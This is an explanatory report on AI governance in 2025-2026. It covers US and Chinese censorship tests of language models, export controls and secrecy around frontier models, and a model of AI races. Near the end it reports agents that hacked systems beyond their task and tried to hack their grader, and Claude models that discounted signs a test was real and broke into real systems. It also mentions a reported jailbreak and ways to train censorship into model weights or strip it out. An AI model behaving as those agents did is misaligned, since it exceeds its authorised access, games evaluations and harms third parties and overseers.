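President Trump signed an order titled "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government" on 23 July 2025, the same day he released his action plan. It allows federal agencies to buy only language models that are ideologically neutral and "truth-seeking", which includes being accurate and admitting uncertainty. Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

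Trump could point to a real failure in 2024, when Google's Gemini produced pictures of Vikings and popes with the wrong race or sex because Google had tried too hard to make its images diverse. But the order's examples of ideology, such as critical race theory and "transgenderism", come from one side of American politics. An official could use the word "neutral" mainly against opinions the president dislikes.

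In December 2025, the White House budget office issued instructions that were milder than the order's title suggests. Agencies had until March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. They must ask sellers for documents about the model and its acceptable uses, and give users a way to report bad answers. Developers do not have to hand over their weights or pass a political test like China's. If a seller breaks the terms and does not fix the problem, the agency can end the contract and charge the seller for removing the system. Agencies can make exceptions for national security systems.

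China's rules govern what any public chatbot may tell more than a billion people, and a company that breaks them can lose the right to operate. The American order applies only to what federal agencies buy, so a company that breaks it can lose a federal customer, but OpenAI or Google may still sell the public a chatbot that defends diversity programmes or attacks the president.

The order could affect the public indirectly. Training a separate model for the government is expensive, so a developer might instead change the model it sells to everyone. The Defense Department's treatment of Anthropic also gives companies reason to fear that a dispute over terms will lose them more than one contract. This pressure is hard to measure because outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company changed its model to please officials or for another reason.

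### Tests of censorship in Chinese models

Pan and Xu measured refusals with 145 questions about Chinese politics. They took the topics from events censored on social media, Human Rights Watch reports, and Wikipedia pages China had blocked. They put each question to four Chinese and five American models in 100 separate conversations. With Chinese prompts, Baichuan refused 60 per cent of the time, DeepSeek about 36, Ernie Bot 32 and ChatGLM 10. The American models refused between 0 and 2.8 per cent of the time.

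Some answers were false, which is worse than a refusal. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist who worked on nuclear weapons. About 22 per cent of DeepSeek's responses were completely inaccurate, compared with 6 to 10 per cent for the American models.

Pan and Xu also examined whether regulation explained the gap. Chinese models refused far less often on 30 less sensitive topics, which suggests they were not simply worse or more cautious in general. ChatGLM, which refused least, came out before the 2023 rules took effect. However, one early model is weak evidence, and Pan and Xu do not claim to have proved that the rules caused the refusals.

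In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked models for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, changing only the names of the cities and the government. Four Chinese models refused 86.1 per cent of the requests set in China, 24.0 per cent of those set in a foreign democracy, and 28.5 per cent of those set in invented places. Kimi, for example, offered a practical plan for a petition in a Canadian city but directed the user to official channels when the cities were Chinese. The four American models refused 22.9 per cent of requests set in China, perhaps because such activity is more dangerous there, and none set abroad.

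The Chinese models were also more likely to refuse requests to organise people than requests to express an opinion, even when the aim was to support the government. That matches earlier research on Chinese social media, where censors often left criticism alone but removed posts that could bring crowds together. But the models also refused 42 per cent of requests that criticised a government without organising anyone. China's system therefore seems to block more in chatbots than is needed to prevent protests, as one would expect if developers fear failing the test. Liu and colleagues did not find a statistically significant overall gap between Chinese and American models in refusing harmful political requests compared with other harmful ones, so their strongest result is about how the same model treats different countries.

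The US government's CAISI measured how often AI models agree with Chinese official claims. It used 190 questions and found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models did, according to iHLS's *Study Flags Security Gaps and CCP Alignment in Chinese DeepSeek AI Models*. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) gives the rates for DeepSeek V3.1 as 5 per cent in English and 12 per cent in Chinese, against 2 to 3 per cent for the American models.

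Those numbers are much lower than the figure from a House committee, which claimed that up to 85 per cent of DeepSeek's responses were altered or suppressed to suit the party, as reported by Taipei Times (2025). Such rates depend heavily on which questions the testers choose and what they count as censorship. They don't measure the share of all answers that are censored, since most people ask chatbots about things like recipes, homework and code.

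CEIAS found that censorship can affect questions about other countries too. It asked four Chinese models the same 40 questions about 37 countries and territories. When asked how Australia viewed the international order, Kimi K2.5's answer soon turned to China's development "under the leadership of the Communist Party of China". On the ten most affected topics, material about China displaced much of the answer in 24 per cent of cases in English and 59 per cent in Mandarin. CEIAS used an AI model to score the answers and did not test any non-Chinese models for comparison, so the exact rates are uncertain.

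Results from other tests differ on how much the language of a question matters. In NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, the model's answers agreed with about 26 per cent of party talking points in Chinese but only 7 per cent in English. *Controlling information in the age of AI*, based on more than 100 prompts to three Chinese chatbots, reports almost identical answers in Mandarin, English, French and Japanese. The models tested differ, and consumer apps may add filters that a test of the weights alone would miss. A user in Europe therefore cannot assume that asking in English avoids the problem.

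Some models from outside China also avoid politics. According to *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025), the Russian models GigaChat and YandexGPT very often refused questions about political figures when asked in Russian, and Claude and GPT refused more often in Chinese than in other languages. A model can also refuse because it does not know who the person is.

### From refusals to official wording

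People can notice a refusal and look elsewhere, but they may not notice a smooth answer that repeats the government's account. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, tested nine models that can interpret images, using politically sensitive photographs and questions about their subjects. Some responses described the tanks near Tiananmen Square in 1989 as a "military parade". In four generations of Alibaba's Qwen models, refusals mostly declined while official framing, meaning answers that advance the government's account, became much more common:

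| Model | Refusals | Official framing |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 9.0% | 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 5.4% | 7.2% |
| Qwen3-VL | 2.0% | 21.4% |
| Qwen3.5 | 4.6% | 33.0% |

The newer models were somewhat larger and wrote much longer answers, so changes in censorship may not explain the whole trend. The human experts who checked a sample also often disagreed about what counts as official framing. But the AI judge used for these figures missed more than half of the cases that most of the experts identified, which suggests the true rates are higher.

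The December 2025 report *The Party's AI*, from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, likewise covers the censorship of politically sensitive images. Schneier (2025), in *Chinese Surveillance and AI*, quotes a summary of the report that also lists AI in criminal justice, automated control of online information, and Chinese companies' platforms abroad. Chinese citizens may therefore encounter AI censorship even if they never use a chatbot, because AI can help filter what other people post. The institute chose these areas partly because they had changed quickly or offered new evidence, so the report does not cover Chinese AI as a whole.

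### Running Chinese models abroad

The Chinese government cannot order an American not to modify a downloaded Chinese model. The download includes any censorship that the developer trained into the model, but not the filters on the company's website.

DeepSeek's R1 had learned to censor some topics. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) collected about 10,000 English prompts that R1 censored and three American models did not consider harmful. They chose the prompts because R1 censored them, so the size of the collection doesn't show how often R1 censors. To measure that more fairly, they wrote 30 new questions on each of 96 sensitive topics. R1 censored every question on 66 of the topics, usually by skipping its normal reasoning and giving a stock answer in praise of China. The next version, from May 2025, was the most tightly controlled model DeepSeek had released up to then,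 according to tests cited in China Media Project's *China's Global AI Firewall* (2025).

The six smaller models that DeepSeek trained to imitate R1's answers censored less than a third of one per cent of the same prompts. DeepSeek had built them from existing Qwen and Llama models, using examples that probably contained little about Chinese politics. When Naseh and colleagues added just 30 censored answers about Taiwan to the training examples for another small model, it censored 95.5 per cent of new questions about Taiwan. Developers can add political censorship with little training data and without noticeably reducing a model's mathematical ability.

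Developers can also remove much of R1's censorship. The American company Perplexity retrained R1 with 40,000 prompts on about 300 censored topics, and the new version censored none of the 10,000 test prompts. But when Naseh and colleagues got the original R1 to answer, an AI judge rated its answers more accurate than those of Perplexity's version in 58 per cent of comparisons. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) concludes that R1's censorship isn't permanent but can't be removed cleanly.

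Cheaper methods leave more behind. Many people download "uncensored" versions of Chinese models, whose makers have changed the weights to stop refusals. Ko (2026), in *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased*, tested one of these, based on a recent Qwen model, with pairs of opposing statements. The score for each pair was

score = P(yes to the statement on Taiwan's side) − P(yes to the statement on Beijing's side)

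where P is the probability that the model agrees. A score of +1 means complete agreement with Taiwan's side and −1 complete agreement with Beijing's. The change ended the model's refusals to discuss the 1989 protests and raised its scores by 0.21 to 0.34, but the model still agreed that Taiwan is part of the People's Republic of China. Ko is a member of Taiwan's parliament and has a stake in the answer. But similar statements about Japan, New Zealand and South Korea did not produce the same shifts between scripts, so the method does not seem to create bias where there is none.

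Ko also found the problem in an American model. The probability that Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Bolt agreed that Taiwan is part of the People's Republic was 0.91 when the sentence was in the Simplified characters used in mainland China, 0.06 in the Traditional characters used in Taiwan, and 0.03 in English. Web pages in Simplified characters use Beijing's terms about Taiwan 3.7 times as often as pages in Traditional characters, so the model may have learned to associate the script with Beijing's views. Nvidia also used some training material generated by Chinese models, and Ko could not determine which source was responsible.

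Blocking Chinese apps would not solve this, because the text is already on the open web and no Chinese company has to be involved. Ko had more success by placing four sentences of instructions before the user's question, which raised the uncensored Qwen's scores above 0.9 in both scripts and in English. An American company that builds a product on a Chinese model can add such instructions, but it first has to know which subjects to check.

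## Secrecy about models and research

Governments also restrict access to AI systems and research developed in their own countries. American officials did so several times in 2026, mostly to keep them from foreign rivals and hackers, and each time people in the United States also lost access or information.

### Why governments keep AI secret

A trained model is a file, so anyone who copies its weights has a working model without paying for the research or computing power. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* puts the cost of a frontier training run at close to $1 billion. It adds that a rival would have to steal a model before its release to reach the frontier rather than stay a few months behind. A government that sees AI as a race therefore has the most reason to guard unreleased models, which the public knows least about.

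The other main reason for secrecy is the risk of misuse. A model that finds flaws in software helps both the people who repair it and the people who attack it. In *Locked Down*, Leicht writes that security hawks cannot accept unrestricted AI because of all the ways it will strengthen the state's enemies. He does not think the resulting restrictions are malicious, and describes many of them as hurried improvisation.

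A restriction meant for foreigners can cause people at home to lose access to a product they use. Outside researchers may be unable to check a finding, and judges and legislators cannot easily review a decision if they have not seen the rules behind it.

### The June 2026 order

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed the order inviting developers to submit frontier models for federal review. The text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out this process:

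1. Federal agencies create a classified test of how well models can hack. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
2. A developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners".
3. The government and the developer choose those partners together, partly to help protect critical infrastructure.

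The public may wait longer than 30 days, because the partners get the model first. Trump presented the order as a way to protect national security and "global AI dominance", and wrote that it did not authorise compulsory licensing. A commentary in Just Security argues that he could not lawfully have imposed licensing without a law from Congress.

Officials have good reason to classify the test itself, because developers can tune a model to questions they have seen and a detailed list of hacking tasks might help attackers. These reasons do not apply to the rest of the process, such as the deadlines or how officials choose partners.

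### How a rule about foreigners switched off two models

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of its powerful Mythos models for general use. Three days later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the company in a letter that it now needed a licence to give foreigners access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. An official told Axios that another company claimed to have "jailbroken" Mythos, meaning that it had got around the model's safeguards (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026). The official said the administration had asked Anthropic to pause the release and turned to export controls when that failed.

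The letter restricted only foreigners, but Americans lost both models within hours:

1. American export rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. Lawyers call this a *deemed export*.
2. The Commerce Department can impose a licence requirement on a single company through a confidential letter. It does this fairly often for chip sales to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, which calls the breadth of this letter unprecedented.
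3. The letter covered foreigners everywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Only US citizens and lawful residents were exempt.
4. Anthropic could not reliably check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

Even a nationality check that was 99.9 per cent accurate would have been risky for the company. Among 100 million users, it would have misclassified 100,000, and each foreigner the company let in as a result could have been a violation.

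Anthropic disputed the danger. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the reported technique as little more than asking the model to read code and fix its flaws. The company said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but a security researcher who reviewed the findings agreed. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, quotes her as saying that the people who reported the problem had asked "questions normal defenders would ask AI". The government published no evidence that would let others judge the danger for themselves.

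The legal basis was also doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a user who sends Fable a question never sees its weights or source code, which makes it hard to argue that Anthropic has released the technology to that user. The department could answer that a rival can train its own model on a large number of Fable's answers. But under the export rules, giving a foreigner in the United States the machine-readable version of a program is not a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, was more favourable to the government, calling its authority plausible and the facts murky.

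Legion LegalTech, an American company, sued the government over the order on 23 June (The Next Web, 2026). A week later, after Anthropic had added safeguards, Lutnick withdrew the controls, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*. Access returned on 1 July, after 19 days without it.

The shutdown did not shorten the United States' lead over China in capability by the full nineteen days, about a tenth of a six-month lead, because Anthropic could keep developing new models, although its foreign staff could not use its best existing ones. The country did lose some of the benefit of having the models. The think tank CEPA argues that the shutdown hurt the people who defend computer systems, whom the order of 2 June was supposed to help.

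### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

OpenAI had planned to open GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June, while Anthropic's models were still unavailable. Instead, it released the model only to a small group of partners and told the government who they were. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the restriction "bad news" and said the government had requested it. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

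Adam Conner, who wrote that account for the left-leaning think tank, concludes that the review is voluntary in name only. OpenAI agreed to the request, but it had just seen what happened after Anthropic refused one. Altman's reaction suggests that OpenAI would not have limited the release on its own. Two cases in one month do not show that a permanent system exists, though VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the administration has since "rejected or pulled back several models". He does not name the models or his sources.

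Officials finished the framework for these reviews around the end of July and declined to publish it. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists questions that remained unanswered in October, including which models the framework covers and whether developers may still share models with foreign governments. If the framework stopped developers from working with Britain's AI Security Institute, Americans would lose one of the few outside checks on their own companies' models. The institute tested Fable's safeguards before launch and publishes some of the most detailed findings on what frontier models can do.

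*Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) explains that the nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and then sued. In September the government released 132 pages, but Marcus (2026) thought they revealed the framework only "very partly" (*Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). On 30 October the government refused to release any of the other 30 records it had found, despite an agreement with Protect Democracy the month before, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

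The withheld records total only 60 pages, seven of them the framework itself, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). Protect Democracy had also asked who the trusted partners were and what legal authority the government was using. To withhold the framework, officials cited exemptions for classified information, information protected by another law, and internal deliberations. Courts do not usually let an agency withhold a finished policy as deliberation once the agency is applying it, so the government may have to rely on the other two exemptions.

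The White House says it discussed the framework with OpenAI and Anthropic, so at least two of the companies under review know something about the rules, while their customers do not. A columnist for Semafor noted that the United States does not use secret methods to approve medicines or test car safety. But he doubted that officials were hiding much, because nobody yet has a reliable way to evaluate these models. If he is right, publishing the framework would let outside experts help improve it.

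### The cryptography findings

The most serious case concerned encryption, which protects bank transfers and private messages with mathematical problems that would take computers too long to solve. In 2026, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI separately found weaknesses in some of this mathematics while testing unreleased models. According to VandeHei, the companies had been privately discussing their progress with the administration since the summer.

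On 2 December three federal bodies, including the NSA, said there was no immediate and widespread threat. But in a separate notice that day, the NSA called the findings a serious danger to the encryption that guards sensitive data, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found* (2026). The next day The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to pause their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The newspaper relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter, as Faisal (2026) notes in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*.

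VandeHei also reported a request to pause, and said some intelligence officials feared that China could steal the research. Barrett (2026) writes in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* that the NSA disputed these reports on 8 December and said it was not slowing AI. Any request was made in private, so outsiders cannot tell which account is right.

Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI did not mention a pause in their joint statement of 5 December. They said that the weaknesses had always existed, posed no immediate threat to the public, and did not affect the newer *post-quantum* standards, which are designed to withstand future quantum computers. They would not publish their methods and did not name the affected systems. But they moved up their own switch to post-quantum encryption by several years, to the first half of 2027.

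A hospital's computer manager reading this would know that some encryption is weak but not whether the hospital uses it. The companies can reasonably argue that even naming an algorithm would tell attackers where to look, and that the manager should switch to the new standards anyway. But few organisations can replace everything at once, and the statement doesn't help them decide what to replace first. Independent cryptographers also can't check the claim that there is no immediate threat, which matters because a spy agency can record encrypted messages now and read them years later.

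Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT cryptographer and Turing Award winner, accepts this kind of secrecy but opposes a pause. She welcomes coordination with security agencies over what to disclose and when (Goldwasser, 2026, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*). She argues that encryption became trustworthy through decades of open attempts to break it, and that nobody can assume a mathematical discovery will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Her company sells encryption products, but her argument does not depend on that.

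A rival has to steal a model's weights, but a mathematician in Beijing with a good enough model could find the same weakness independently. Chinese models are only months behind, so secrecy probably protects the methods for a limited time. The best argument for pausing the research is that nobody can steal work that hasn't been done. But then the American government would not know which of its own systems a rival could break.

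### An earlier dispute over cryptography

The NSA had a similar conflict with university researchers in the 1970s. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published a way for strangers to communicate secretly without first agreeing on a key. In July 1977 an NSA employee, Joseph Meyer, wrote to the IEEE, an engineers' association, that papers planned for a conference might violate arms export rules. He wrote as a private member, and the NSA said it had not asked him to write.

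Stanford's lawyers thought they could defend a professor more easily than a student, so Hellman presented two students' papers himself that October. The government prosecuted nobody. In 1978 Justice Department lawyers advised that using the export rules to stop researchers from publishing such ideas was probably unconstitutional.

The dispute ended in a compromise in 1981, when a panel of academics and officials recommended that researchers voluntarily show their papers to the NSA before publication. The agency could request changes but not order them. It requested few, and the practice faded. Methods that academics published in those years later protected online banking and shopping. Mathematicians at Britain's GCHQ had found much the same methods by the early 1970s, but the British government kept them secret until 1997, so the public did not benefit from their work.

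This history supports Goldwasser's case for continuing research but is weaker evidence for publishing everything. Hellman wanted to publish a way to protect messages, while Anthropic and OpenAI have found ways to attack encryption that people still use. The companies would also find it harder to refuse a voluntary request. Hellman could ignore Meyer's letter and keep his job, but an AI company that offends the government may have trouble releasing its next model.

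### China's limits on researchers

China has put more of its restrictions on people. In early 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States. The officials reportedly worried that travellers might reveal confidential information, or that the United States might detain them and use them in negotiations. Other news reports said that some DeepSeek employees had to hand in their passports. The Chinese government has published no such rules, so it is hard to know how many people these restrictions affect.

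Yet DeepSeek published R1's weights and a detailed report on how it trained the model. Its researchers could therefore share their results worldwide but might not be free to discuss them at a conference in California. These limits are more closely connected to competition with the United States than China's chatbot censorship is, because the reported reasons for them concern American access to Chinese knowledge.

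Chinese law also requires secrecy about security flaws. Since 2021 companies have had to report flaws in their products to the government within two days, and nobody may give details of an unpublished flaw to foreign organisations other than the product's maker. Late that year a ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba's cloud division, which had found a severe flaw in Log4j, a widely used American software tool. Alibaba had told the software's maintainers but had not promptly told the ministry. The rule lets officials warn Chinese companies about flaws, but it also gives China's hackers a chance to exploit them first. Americans have to trust that the NSA, which both protects and breaks encryption, will not likewise use what Anthropic and OpenAI told it for hacking.

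### When secrecy is worth its cost

The risk of theft and misuse is a good reason to guard model weights and working attack methods, but a much weaker reason to hide the rules that officials apply to companies. Knowing how many days the NSA has for a review, or which law the Commerce Department relies on, would not help China build a better model.

Secrecy about rules also makes mistakes harder to find. Bloomberg published Lutnick's letter four days after he sent it. Lawyers could then see that it cited a regulation on military intelligence users in particular countries, such as China and Russia, although the letter itself restricted foreigners from every country. If the letter had stayed secret, a company such as Legion would have had to challenge it without knowing its contents.

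The public also cannot tell whether officials are treating companies equally. Conner imagines an administration giving early access to one political party's national committee but not the other's. There is no evidence that this has happened, but nobody outside the government could rule it out while the list of partners is secret. The Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic made the June letter look like possible retaliation, and publishing the reasons for the letter might have cleared the department that sent it.

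Anthropic itself says the government should be able to block unsafe releases, through a transparent process set out in law. Under one such process, proposed in War on the Rocks, a defence website, Congress would create a review agency that had to confirm a danger independently and give its reasons in writing. Companies could challenge the agency's orders in court, and the orders would lapse if the agency missed its deadlines, whereas the June letter had no such time limit.

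Judges would sometimes have to hear evidence about a model's dangers in private, as they already do when agencies ask to spy on people inside the United States. For decades, the court that handles those requests heard almost exclusively from the government. In 2015 Congress told it to appoint outside lawyers to argue the other side in important cases, and a court reviewing secret findings about AI would need a similar arrangement.

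## Whether leading in AI makes a country's people safer

American officials kept AI systems and research from foreigners in 2026 partly because they assumed that Americans are safer when their country is ahead. Trump made that assumption explicit in Ireland, where he said that "whoever wins AI wins" and argued that winning would help deal with the technology's risks, according to AsiaOne. He gave no details of how it would do so. He accepted that "we can put guardrails" on AI, but blamed unnamed "negative forces" for warning of "things that won't happen".

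Leading in AI could make a country's people safer in several ways. The country could find and repair flaws in its own software before foreign hackers exploit them. Its armed forces could deter an attack. Its companies could also pause development to test their systems and still be ahead when they resumed. Dario Amodei's argument for a lead depends heavily on this extra time for testing.

### Amodei's case for leading and slowing down

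*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), the essay behind the reporter's question to Trump, gives two reasons for slowing down. First, AI has advanced much faster since about the summer because AI systems increasingly help to build their successors. Second, a large group of OpenAI's AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models. The agents also tried to hack the program that graded their work. They hurt nobody and did little economic damage, but Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group that behaved just as badly could hijack computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

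He proposes three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside inspectors the kind of access its employees have. Anthropic promised to do this whatever its competitors did.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of development, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as each side can check that the other is keeping it.

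Companies would keep training new models in the meantime. Supporters call this "pacing" to distinguish it from a pause. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, thezvi quotes a supporter who compares a pause to braking a car, and pacing to not fitting it with a rocket engine.

Amodei thinks democracies can slow AI development by no more than their lead over projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party, as Bauschard explains. If they slowed down more, he warns, the Chinese projects would pull ahead and run the risks that American companies are trying to prevent. Even without an accident, those projects could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

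Amodei writes that "even an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the danger, but the American lead was only about four to eight months for most of 2026. Even if American companies used all of that lead to work on safety, the rest of the time would have to come from a larger lead or from Chinese cooperation. In an earlier interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei favoured export controls because holding back a rival widens the lead without making American companies hurry. Anthropic makes a similar case in a paper on the United States and China in 2028, calling computing power the most important ingredient of frontier models and urging democracies not to squander their lead in it.

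### How a lead would become security

Bauschard asks what a lead in AI would allow one side to do to the other. A higher place on a leaderboard is not necessarily dangerous, but it would be dangerous if China could use AI to attack American weapons and power stations and American systems could not detect the attack or recover from it. He would also ask whether a lead helps attackers or defenders, whether it works outside a test, whether it survives the other side's countermeasures, and whether it lasts beyond the next model release.

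He also points out that a good model does not produce drones. A country still has to obtain the minerals, build the factories, train the engineers and move the equipment to where the fighting is, so it could have the best AI and still be weaker. The same applies to safety at home. A model that finds software flaws protects a hospital only if the hospital can use it and has staff to install the fixes.

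Bauschard sees a contradiction in Amodei's essay because Amodei warns that AI may escape human control but treats Chinese AI as an obedient weapon. This is not quite fair, since Amodei considers both the possibility that a Chinese project has an accident and the possibility that it avoids one. Bauschard's worry that a very large American lead could frighten China into acting is more serious. If Chinese leaders thought that American companies were about to gain an overwhelming advantage, they might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American AI effort while they still could.

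### A mathematical model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, worked out how much caution a lead allows. They imagined several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI, and described the race with a few quantities:

- *Capability* (c) is how far a team would get if it took no precautions. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ. A high μ means that skill matters much more than risk-taking.
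- *Safety* (s) runs from 0, for no precautions, to 1, for complete safety. It is also the chance that the team's AI works without causing a disaster.
- A team's *score* is c − s, because precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds its AI first and wins.
- *Enmity* (e) is how bad a rival's success seems compared with a disaster. At 0 a team does not care who wins. At 1 it would find a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

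A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e.

Suppose there are two teams, A and B, and each knows the other's capability. A is ahead by Δ, the difference between their capabilities. The result follows in four steps:

1. If A chooses safety s, B can overtake only by choosing a safety level just below s − Δ.
2. If B does this, it wins and can expect a payoff of about s − Δ.
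3. If B holds back, A wins and B can expect (1 − e)s.
4. B therefore holds back as long as (1 − e)s is at least s − Δ, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.

A wants to be as safe as it can while still winning. If Δ is no larger than e, it chooses s = Δ/e, and the chance of disaster is 1 − Δ/e. If Δ is larger than e, it chooses complete safety.

If enmity is 0.5 and A has a small lead of 0.1, the highest safety level A can choose without B overtaking it is 0.2, which leaves an 80 per cent chance of disaster. If A chose 0.5 instead, B could win with a safety level just under 0.4. B would cut its precautions and overtake, because it would expect a payoff of about 0.4 from winning and only 0.25 from holding back. With a large lead of 0.4, A can choose a safety level of 0.8, and the chance of disaster falls to 20 per cent.

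| Chance of disaster | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small lead (0.1) | 90% | 80% | 60% |
| Large lead (0.4) | 60% | 20% | 0% |

Supporters of the race can use these numbers to argue that the United States should build a large lead, because only a country far ahead can be careful without being overtaken. Critics can use the same numbers to argue that racing makes the winner reckless when the teams are close.

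The table also shows that halving enmity helps as much as doubling the lead. The four steps depend on B's enmity, because A has to guard against being overtaken. If A is the United States and B is China, American safety depends partly on how much China would mind an American victory. The Trump administration's promise of "global AI dominance" gives Chinese leaders a reason to mind more. Shultz (2026) makes a related complaint in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, accusing Amodei of promoting an AI Cold War.

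The number of teams matters too. If everyone's capability is public and μ is smaller than e, the average chance of disaster among n teams is

1 − μ/(e(n + 1)).

With μ at 0.6 and enmity at 1, the risk is 80 per cent for two teams and 90 per cent for five, because the top two of five are usually closer in capability. Two teams that know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, face a lower risk, 70 per cent, because a team that knows it is close behind also knows that taking a risk could win the race. Frequent estimates of the gap between the United States and China might therefore do some harm. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, are less pessimistic about information, because states may also discover that they are far apart and compete less.

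### What the race model assumes

In the model, Δ is the lead relative to the delay that complete safety would require, so applying the formula to the real lead requires a guess at that delay. If complete safety took the one to two years that Amodei wants, and the lead were four to eight months, Δ would be between about 0.17 and 0.67. At an enmity of 0.5, the chance of disaster would then range from 67 per cent to zero. These figures are not a forecast. The formula explains why a lead might matter but cannot establish whether the present American lead is large enough.

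The model by Armstrong and colleagues also does not support gaining a lead by any means. It gives each team its capability at the start, before the team decides how many precautions to take. A country that moves ahead by skipping tests has raised its score by giving up safety, so it has no extra lead that would let it take more precautions later. Better chips or researchers would increase its capability. This distinction matters for Abiri's premise that speed is worth the protection a country gives up for it.

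Real competitors keep developing AI after one of them takes the lead, which contradicts another assumption, that the race ends when somebody wins and only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. If a Chinese company reached the same level six months later with weaker precautions, its AI could still harm Americans. An American lead would help only if Americans used those months to build defences or to persuade the Chinese company to be more careful.

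Later work changes other parts of the model:

- In *To regulate or not* (2019), the race takes many rounds and a setback hurts only the developer that ignored safety. That gives developers a selfish reason to be careful, but it leaves out harm to the public.
- In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a disaster harms both sides equally whoever causes it. Because it is just as bad for a team that waits, it drops out of the decision, and both sides race however large the disaster would be.
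- Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, let companies promise part of the prize to good causes, which makes losing less painful. Suppose the winner of the close race above had to give away half, and each company thought this use of the money only a fifth as bad as a disaster. The chance of disaster would fall from 80 to 64 per cent. Governments could promise to share the benefits of AI in the same way, but no court could make the winner keep its word.

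People also behave somewhat as these models predict. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind chose unsafe development more often. If governments react similarly, a growing American lead could make American companies more careful and Chinese ones less so. Participants also responded to what their opponent had just done, so caution on one side might encourage it on the other. But governments have more time to think than people playing a game, and much more to lose.

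*Against racing to AGI* also argues that developers can safely build AI only up to some level of capability, and that safety research raises that limit. When developers race, they spend less time at each level of capability, so they know less about safety when they reach the next. A country can therefore stay ahead of its rival and still build dangerous AI before it knows how to control it.

### The incidents and pauses of 2026

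American companies were ahead of China in AI when their models began breaking into real computer systems. Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models did so during security tests. The company had told the models they were in a simulation, but a setup mistake gave them internet access. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted signs that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt to hide what they had done. CNN and The Indian Express reported that Meta and Google had also confirmed that their models entered real companies' systems during tests.

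These cases count against a simple version of Trump's claim. The companies' lead gave them time to make their tests safer, but they used too little of it. Leading also exposed them to some accidents first, because nobody else had models of that kind to test.

OpenAI's next actions fit the claim better. In August it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. It then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), frontier training now runs without live internet access. Reuters reported that the company also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model did not meet its standards in tests of alignment, which is whether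 an AI system does what people intend.

The two pauses lasted less than four weeks in total, a small part of the American lead. OpenAI's next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, still ranked well above any Chinese model. So a leading company could stop for a few weeks without losing its position. But the company stopped because something had gone wrong, and the lead had not made it stop earlier.

### National and commercial rivalry

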